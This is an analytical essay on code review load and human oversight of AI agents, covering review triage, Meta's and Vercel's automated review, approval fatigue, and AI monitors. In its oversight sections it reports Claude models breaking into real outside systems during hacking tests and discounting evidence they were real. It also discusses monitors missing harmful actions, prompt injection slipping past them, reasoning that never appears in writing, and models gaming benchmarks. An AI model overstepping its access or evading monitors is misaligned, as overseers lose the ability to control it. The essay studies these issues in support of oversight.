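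This gives some support to the theory of Catalini and colleagues, which assumes that machine checking is less reliable because the checker shares the author's blind spots. It also suggests that buying a second AI reviewer from another company may help less than it seems. A test or proof checker complements an AI reviewer better because it fails for different reasons.

A reviewer can share the author's blind spots, most obviously when both are the same model, which is common. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code. Sumner also used Claude to check Claude's code, but the reviewing copies saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught real bugs, including code that compiled and looked plausible but released memory that another part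 of the program was still using. A fresh copy can avoid repeating the author's line of thought, but it can't supply facts about the project that the model lacks.

Language models that grade text tend to favour text they wrote themselves. If the same holds for code, an AI reviewer could approve weak AI-written changes and criticise good human ones. The bias may be smaller for bugs than for design questions, which leave more room for taste.

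Adding checkers can also make each one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied why teams of AI agents sometimes act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave problems to others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. For example, two agents that each miss 20% of faults would both miss the same fault 4% of the time if their misses were independent. If working together raised each agent's miss rate to 35%, that figure would rise to about 12%, even if their misses were still independent.

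A team can try to prevent this by assigning reviewers who only check. In Sumner's port, the reviewing agents' only job was to find problems in the code, and they wrote none of it themselves.

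## Deciding what people still need to read

Even with good machine checks, a team's reviewers have limited hours, so they have to choose which changes to read. They can use each hour where it prevents the most harm.

### A rule for spending reviewers' time

For each change, multiply the chance that it contains a fault by the harm if the fault gets through and by the chance that a reviewer would catch it. Dividing the result by the minutes of reading gives the expected harm that each minute prevents, and reviewers should start where that figure is highest. Suppose three changes to the accounting software are waiting, with these invented figures:

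| Change | Chance of a fault | Harm if missed | Chance that review catches it | Minutes of reading | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text edit on a help page | 2% | $50 | 90% | 1 | $0.90 |
| Routine feature | 20% | $1,000 | 60% | 30 | $4 |
| Change to card payments | 5% | $100,000 | 50% | 60 | $42 |

The payment change comes first because a fault in it could charge thousands of customers twice, although it is only a quarter as likely to be faulty as the feature. In one hour, a reviewer can either read the payment change and prevent an expected loss of $2,500, or read the feature and 30 text edits and prevent an expected loss of $147. The harm is the hardest figure to guess, but the payment change would still narrowly come first if the true harm were a tenth as large.

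The rule also shows when to stop reviewing. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, or about $1.67 a minute, reading the text edit costs more than it saves, so the team should merge it on automated checks alone.

Machine checks can move other changes below that line. If an AI reviewer finds three quarters of the feature's faults and the agent fixes them, the chance of a fault falls to 5% and reading prevents only $1 of harm a minute. This assumes a person would spot the remaining faults as easily as the ones the AI found. Without the AI review, reading would also prevent only $1 of harm a minute if the only available reviewer didn't know that part of the program and would catch 15% of faults instead of 60%.

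Reviewers can also prioritize within a single change, since 20 lines out of 600 may determine how much a customer pays. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a tool that picks out the parts of an AI-written change that most need human review and explains why. It prioritizes correctness, security and performance over style.

### Reading some changes at random

If people never read text edits, they won't find out if their 2% estimate is wrong. Suppose the team merges 1,000 text edits a month and a reviewer reads 50 at random, which takes 50 minutes. She expects to find about one fault. If she finds five, the true rate is probably nearer 10%, and reading text edits is worth about as much per minute as reading the feature. The sample may catch too few faults to justify the time by itself, but the team can use it to decide whether to keep skipping these changes.

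Reading a random sample of changes can also reveal ones that the team has put in the wrong group. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken authentication. An AI reviewer flagged it, but a team that sorted changes by size would have let it through without human review.

Anthropic's other figures also suggest that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people need to read it. Its AI reviewer raised an average of 7.5 issues on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. The large changes therefore had under 0.75 issues per 100 lines, and the small ones had over one. Not all of these issues were serious, but a person may find as much in a minute of reading a small change as in a minute of reading a large one.

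The payment code still needs a full reading, because a sample would miss most of the individual faults.

### How Meta chooses

Meta has tried this kind of selection on a very large scale. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while lines per human-submitted change rose 105.9%. Together, these figures imply about 3.1 times as many lines per developer. They also report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, but not by how much, and that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

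Meta already had a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a serious failure in the live product. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If ten changes in 1,000 cause incidents, six of them are among the 100 flagged. For a reviewer who reads only flagged changes, about one in 17 is dangerous, compared with one in 100 overall, but she doesn't read the other four dangerous changes.

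Meta's newer system, RADAR, uses this score to decide which changes can merge without human review. An AI-written change must first come from an approved source and stay out of excluded areas, such as code covered by financial-reporting law. Its risk score must then fall below a limit. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that everything is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher, for example because the change only removes unused code. A person reviews any change that fails one of these steps. Changes that pass them all merge after a delay, during which a person can still stop them.

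Simple automated edits that follow fixed rules can skip the separate checks, because people approve the rule once instead of every result. The default is stricter for changes written by people, and only the 5% with the lowest risk scores qualify. Authors can merge these changes immediately and have a colleague review them afterwards, or skip review if the changes pass further tests.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. RADAR was built to select safe changes, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people. In the example above, the unflagged changes cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones even when both groups get the same review.

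Meta later raised the risk limit so that the safest half of changes could qualify, instead of the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues say safety held up, but they report reverts and incidents only for the whole period, which could hide an increase after the limit changed.

They also report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible. Houck at DX reads this as 3.3 times as fast, or about 70% less time. Faster human review of the remaining changes would show that RADAR had relieved the reviewers, but the paper doesn't report whether that happened.

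### What happened to the changes people still read

Vercel, which hosts websites, measured this when it tried a similar system on one of its codebases. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* explains that a language model labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, security and stored data count as high risk and need a human reviewer, while changes to styling, tests and documentation count as low risk and can merge without one.

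Developers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes they merged without review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed. This is a fairer comparison than Meta's because both groups were low-risk, although developers chose which changes to have reviewed. The true revert rate for unreviewed changes could still be as high as 0.6%, compared with the observed 0.4% for reviewed ones, but that difference would hardly matter for styling and documentation.

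Reviewers' weekly load fell from 13 changes to about five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers also raised security concerns more often on high-risk changes, but they approved about 12% of them with hardly any scrutiny, the same share as before. This is some evidence that skipping review of safe changes frees attention for risky ones, though Vercel sells the agent it used, and other things may have changed during the trial.

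Vercel's model could mislabel a change whose risk comes from missing code, and the results don't rule this out. The model has to quote evidence of risk from the change, and it defaults to low risk if it finds none. A forgotten permission check leaves no line to quote. The model rated 8% of security changes as low risk. Vercel also requires human review for certain protected files, regardless of the model's rating.

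The one change that caused an incident during Vercel's trial had been labelled high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Review helps only if the reviewer is likely to find the fault, so the rule includes the probability that she will.

Mirage, a software company, describes its more cautious approach in *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*. Low-risk changes merge once an AI reviewer approves them, and people read every one in a weekly review. This removes the wait for human review but saves little reading, and a fault may reach users several days before a person looks at it.

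### What reviewers say would help

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. When asked about the previous six weeks, 62% said keeping up with reviews was difficult and 18% said it wasn't. The table lists some of the burdens they reported.

| Burden | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
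|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

The last two rows are consistent if AI now writes the descriptions. Reviewers would get better written explanations, but the author would be less able to answer questions about them.

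In Newman and colleagues' survey, heavier users of AI review had no less difficulty keeping up, yet 68% said AI had made their own reviewing faster and 11% said slower. This could happen if the number of changes to review grows as quickly as the time per change falls.

When respondents were asked to pick the two most helpful strategies other than AI review, 27% chose having authors review their own work before submitting it, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review. Their highest-ranked way of using AI for review was having authors run it before submission.

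These rankings show what people at one company believe helps. About 9% of those invited responded, and nobody measured whether teams using the favoured strategies caught more faults or finished more work. Still, reviewers have good reason to want better submissions rather than more reviewers, because an extra reviewer would face the same large changes from authors who can't explain them.

### Making each change quicker to check

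Self-review moves some of the checking back to the author. If review is the bottleneck, self-review can be worthwhile even when an author spends 30 minutes to save a reviewer 20, because the reviewer's time is scarcer. Where the same people write and review, it has to save more time than it takes. Self-review is also easy to skip, so one manager in the survey company reruns the AI review on his team's changes to check whether the authors did it.

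An older remedy is to make changes smaller. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites SmartBear's analysis of reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found far fewer defects once they went beyond 200 to 400 lines in one sitting. But splitting a change can also delay it. If an agent divides 1,000 lines into five changes that build on one another, and each waits half a day, the last one merges after two and a half days. Reviewers may also approve each part without noticing that the parts don't fit together.

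Authors can attach evidence to a change, and the right evidence depends on the risk. For a payment change, it might be a test showing that a customer who clicks twice pays once. For a new page layout, a screenshot may be enough. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners, who proposed this kind of risk-specific evidence and sending each change to the owner of the code. But agents can also produce evidence in bulk, and long written assurances give the reviewer more to read, so evidence she can run is better.

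Caps on submissions, such as STOC's limit of five papers per author, protect reviewers but also delay good work. Meta reduces this problem by setting a separate daily limit for each set of standing instructions that its coding agent follows. The limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes, and instructions with a good safety record can get a higher limit. A cap on the number of changes also encourages people to make each one larger, so a team that caps submissions should also limit their size.

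Reviewing the plan before the code can save the most time when the main risk is a misunderstanding. Before agents, a reviewer who objected to the design of a finished change was asking a colleague to throw away days of work. *socialize the plan* (2026) points out that an agent can write the code again from a revised plan. In the invoice example, a colleague could read a one-page plan in five minutes and ask whether the exchange rate should come from the invoice date. If she waited for the code, she would have to look for the same mistake in 1,000 lines.

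Approving a plan doesn't confirm that the code follows it, so someone or something still has to check. Teams may also be moving away from discussing plans before building. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, more developers agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss design with them less in advance. Interviewees explained that it had become easy to build a design and see how it looks.

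### Should people leave the loop?

Some organisations have already adopted opposite rules on human review. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". They also cite Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, a software-security group, whose guidelines require human review of every change.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same split in their 3,100 articles and discussion threads. Practitioners largely accept that full automation would review more changes with less waiting, but disagree about how it would affect quality. Supporters point to AI reviewers that catch most planted bugs. Critics say these tools find style problems and miss faults that appear only under heavy use. Newer benchmark results support the claim that AI reviewers can find bugs, but give less support for their ability to judge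 whether code will be hard to maintain.

Practitioners also disagree about whether review rules slow teams down. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right, because requiring human review for every change adds waiting, while requiring it only for risky changes removes waiting. Vercel's results fit this explanation.

We can't tell from the study how many practitioners hold each view. Agarwal and colleagues had AI read the documents from both a critical and an appreciative angle so that each case would be represented. The documents came disproportionately from early adopters and vendors, and AI may have written some of them.

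Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent-written changes on GitHub that no person reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had run the agent. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author.

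The dispute is partly about benefits that the attention rule leaves out. Houck argues that automated review can approve a change without anyone learning from it. Each decision to skip a review may be sensible, but after a thousand of them the team may no longer understand its own program. In September 2026, Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed with him in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggesting that teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems.

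The Claude Code team has largely accepted not fully understanding its own code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. That is probably true of most large programs, but it is a more serious problem if nobody understands a critical part, such as the payment code.

There is a good case for letting people skip reviewing low-risk changes. Reviewers often approved them without comment, and Vercel found no sign of harm from skipping review. There is no comparable evidence for high-risk changes, because Meta and Vercel both kept human review for those. A team worried about losing knowledge of its code could set aside time for people to read the code they need to learn, instead of requiring approval for every text edit so that reviewers learn from it.

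### Targets for review speed

A manager who sees a long queue may set a target, such as reviewing every change within a day. Reviewers can meet it by skipping changes that don't need human review or by reading everything less carefully, and both shorten the queue equally. At He and colleagues' company, which had a target for merged changes, the share of those changes that got a written human comment fell.

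Reviewers already feel this pressure. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely Orosz shares similar anecdotes of developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, which would give them very fast response times.

According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team tries to minimise the time people spend on review, but counts a reduction as a saving only if reverts and incidents don't rise, since people would otherwise spend that time on repairs. Between June and September 2026, merged changes more than doubled and the share reverted fell by over 40%. This condition is sensible, but it depends on the team noticing faults soon enough to connect them with lighter review.

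A team can make a speed target safer by measuring risky changes separately. Vercel's average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9, but most of that drop could come from safe changes that no longer wait for anyone. Large, risky changes also got their first review sooner, which is better evidence that reviewers have time for them, but the team would still need to know how many faults the reviewers catch.

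Targets for the number of reviews are worse because they reward people for choosing easy work. In the earlier example, a reviewer could spend an hour approving 60 text edits and prevent $54 of expected harm, or spend it reviewing the payment change and prevent $2,500. The hour of text edits would look 60 times as productive if measured by the number of reviews completed.

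## Whether review capacity limits safe oversight

A company can usually revert a bad change after merging it. An agent can do harm much earlier, because while it works it may delete files, send emails or log in to other computers. Overseeing an agent means finding out what it is doing and being able to stop it or undo the result. Applied to oversight, the bottleneck claim becomes an argument in four steps:

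1. People can use AI agents safely only if somebody examines what the agents do.
2. Agents act faster than people can examine their actions.
3. Machine checkers are not yet reliable enough to replace people.
4. Review capacity therefore limits how much work agents can safely do.

The conclusion follows only if human review must grow in proportion to the agents' work. If restricting the agents beforehand or reading only the dangerous actions lets one person oversee 10,000 actions as safely as 100, the first three statements can be true and the fourth false.

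### Limits that need no reader

Suppose the accounting company lets an agent issue refunds. If the payment system rejects any refund over $50 and stops after 100 a day, the agent can't lose more than $5,000 a day, even if no one reviews the refunds. Somebody has to choose and test those limits, but that work doesn't grow with the number of refunds.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified about a million actions that customers' agents took using its models in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Staff who reviewed only those actions would check about one in 125.

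This is a strong objection to the first step, but the 0.8% figure probably makes selective reading look easier than it is. Claude classified each action separately. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder and make the folder public an hour later. An employee could undo either step with a click, but the company can't get the list back from strangers who have downloaded it. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before undoing it. A wrong exchange rate on an invoice is much harder to correct after the customer has filed its taxes than on the day it was sent.

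Limits on a model's access can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Testing the connection beforehand could have prevented all four incidents without anyone reviewing the models' actions.

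The first step therefore holds in a weaker form. People have to review the limits on agents, and then whatever those limits don't cover. A company can leave less to review by giving its agents less access, but this also makes them less useful, since an agent that can't send email, for example, can't use it to answer customers.

### More actions than anyone could read

The second step is hard to dispute. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. One person reading them at one minute each would need about 4,500 working years. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reading those would still take one person 85 working years, so Claude reviewed them. It found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

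The volume of AI output is likely to keep growing, especially inside AI companies. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Anthropic develops its systems twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to an outside group's assessment reported in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

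A few hundred randomly chosen sessions can show how an agent usually behaves, but random sampling is very unlikely to catch rare disasters. If each of the four break-ins filled one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 from the 481 million would have had about one chance in 12,000 of including any of them. A targeted search works far better, provided that somebody knows what to look for. Anthropic ran its widest search for signs of internet access after it had found four such incidents, and it would have had no similar clue to a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

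### When people approve every action

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, and users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic. That rate doesn't show whether users catch harmful actions, although the blog gu-log (2026) treats it as proof that the approvals are a formality. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful user who rejects those ten and another 60 that are merely unhelpful would approve 93%, but so would a careless user who lets all ten through and rejects 70 harmless ones because they look confusing.

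Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as people learning to watch the agent and intervene when necessary, instead of approving each action.

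The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000, and these were the most common:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

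Some of the corrections may have prevented damage. But stopping Claude from doing something dangerous is not among the common reasons for interrupting, and users could interrupt for most of those reasons without reading any commands. The rising interruption rate is good evidence that experienced users actively manage the work, but weaker evidence that they watch for harm.

Some of the extra freedom was probably justified. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

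The agent can also show people where to look by asking questions. Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. But this helps only when the agent is uncertain, and in the four break-ins, the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

People also seem to be less involved when the work is complex. On customers' simplest tasks, 87% of agents' actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

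### Overload without a queue

When a software team has too few reviewers, pull requests pile up and their authors complain. An agent that needs approval also has to wait, but its user can restart it with one keystroke, so the easiest way to relieve the pressure is to approve the request.

Suppose one person supervises ten agents, and each asks for approval 30 times an hour. She has 12 seconds for each request. With 20 agents, she has six. No requests are left waiting in either case, and the company's log lists a human approval for every action. More work gets done with 20 agents, so the team looks more productive by the usual measures. The drop in review time is hard to see in these records, and so is habituation, if it also sets in.

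Harm can also stay hidden for months, whereas customers would ask about a late feature. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out a set that should have been included, which staff found only while assembling records for METR.

The claim that review capacity limits safe oversight is harder to test than the claim that it limits productivity. Long waits for review would support it, but short waits don't count against it, because reviewers can keep up by spending less time on each action. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well the actions of AI agents are overseen, alongside AI's share of the research and the use of computing power. The oversight measure will be informative only if it reflects what reviewers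 catch. The share of actions approved by a person doesn't show this, since it stays at 100% whether the reviewer has 12 seconds for each action or two.

### Checking by other models

Companies already use AI to watch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026): one AI agent reads another's actions and the text in which it plans them, and tries to stop it before it does harm. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model decides whether to approve each action. Willison considers this better than asking tired people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

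A monitor that misses one in ten harmful actions can still greatly reduce how much people have to review. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. If the monitor flags nine of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, people have about 109 actions to examine instead of 10,000. Hiring more reviewers won't help catch the one harmful action the monitor misses each day, because it is never sent to them.

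In this example, the third step of the argument is true because the monitor is not reliable enough to work alone. But the conclusion is false, because the monitor's accuracy limits safety and the reviewers have time to spare. Their time would become the limit again only if the company made them read the unflagged actions, or if the monitor raised more false alarms than they could review.

A miss rate of this size is more serious when there are attackers, because they can keep trying. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. If each attempt had an 11% chance of getting past the monitor, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 69% chance of getting at least one through.

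Monitoring models by reading what they write may also be getting harder. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has also found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This affects human overseers as much as machine ones because both read the same text, and even unlimited review time wouldn't let a person find a plan that the model never wrote down.

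Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies how models work internally, has shifted its priorities partly for this reason and builds monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. Translating that activity into words is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors that use this method. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

This is good support for the third step, especially because it comes from a company that would benefit from saying the opposite. Combining these monitors with ones that read text should help, because the two kinds use different evidence. Combining two text monitors built on the same model would probably help less, since their errors are likely to be correlated.

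### Why the risk is low for now

Even if people can't read most of what agents do and the monitors are unreliable, the risk of catastrophe may still be low. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend) was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the models' training.

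They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If this is right, review capacity does not yet determine the risk of catastrophe, because the models' weaknesses provide most of the protection. That is a reason to worry less about today's models and more about the next few. A company can hire more reviewers or build better monitors, but it will lose the protection of weak models as it makes them stronger.

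The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists code reviews of pull requests among the measures that can block a harmful action, along with sandboxes (closed environments for running code) and protection for the files that contain the models. How reviewers handle a heavy workload therefore affects safety at an AI company. If they approve more changes without reading them, this safeguard weakens even though every rule stays in force.

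Some gaps in oversight have nothing to do with how much time reviewers have. The same report discloses an instance of unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources and no monitoring, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. More reviewers would not have closed that gap, because the company wasn't monitoring those agents.

### Safety research that machines can do and can't judge

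AI has started to do AI safety research, which also needs checking. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), describes an experiment at Anthropic. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

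All ten failures were measurable, which helps explain the success. An agent could try a method, check the score and try again without waiting for anyone to judge the result.

Models have done much worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that.

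With only 92 pairs, these figures are imprecise. Someone tossing a coin would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, so even the best model may have been doing little better than guessing. For the same reason, a score slightly below half doesn't show that newer models have become worse judges. But they do not seem to have improved at this the way they have at mathematics or programming.

People also make many mistakes when choosing between proposals, but adding more reviewers should help. If three people each choose correctly 77% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Three models at 60% would reach only 65% under the same assumption, and models tend to make similar errors. Human reviewers therefore still improve these choices in a way that more computing does not.

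A laboratory whose automated researchers cost little to run may not have to choose between two proposals. If an agent can test a proposal in one night, the laboratory can test both and keep the better one. Human judgement becomes the limit when an experiment is expensive or when nobody has a good way to score the result. Such work adds to what Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap.

The answers to the most important safety questions are hard to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. The automated researchers' results could have the same weakness if the agents improved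 the scores more than the behaviour behind them.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic had become less confident because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too close to full marks for the tests to measure further improvement.

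More reviewers would not solve this, because nobody knows how to interpret the results they would be reading. Companies need better tests, and designing them takes human experts, who are scarce. Human capacity may therefore still limit oversight, but the shortage would be in research rather than in reviewing what agents have done.

### Laws that require oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

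The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This largely fits Anthropic's recommendation that lawmakers should not require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but its reasoning is sound, because mandatory approval adds work without ensuring that people read what they approve.

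Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A regulator could argue that someone with six seconds per decision isn't overseeing them effectively, but would need evidence, and a log full of approvals provides little. A law could do more by requiring companies to test whether their overseers catch planted errors at their normal workload.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. It mostly won't cover ordinary coding agents.

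### Waiting for the evaluators

Another approach is to slow the arrival of stronger models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the leading American AI companies. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a mandatory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

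The value of the wait depends on how many evaluators can work during it. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk team since October 2026. In 60 to 90 days, six people can work roughly 2,000 to 3,000 hours, enough to investigate a limited number of suspicious cases thoroughly. But at a minute per transcript, they could read fewer than 200,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched.

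The wait would therefore help most if the evaluators used it to test the monitors and the limits on agents' access, which cover far more than people can read. For example, evaluators could plant harmful actions and see whether the monitors flag them.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The concern is reasonable, because a large laboratory can pay auditors and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor. But the wait would mostly hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks's objection also doesn't show whether evaluators need the time.

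OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested tying the delay to progress in oversight instead of the calendar. As Kaplan (2026) summarises the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. The laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

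A milestone follows the logic of the oversight argument more closely than a fixed wait does. A 90-day wait ends even if the evaluators still don't understand the model, while a milestone could delay a company for a year or not at all. But the milestone is hard to define. Without settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk, a laboratory might meet its target by improving a monitor's score on familiar cases. Pretraining loss is also an imperfect limit on the model. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

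Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety. Safety work can evidently delay AI development, though a shortage of reviewers may not have caused these slowdowns. Both companies slowed down after models had misbehaved, whereas Pachocki's milestone would require a company to stop before an incident occurred.
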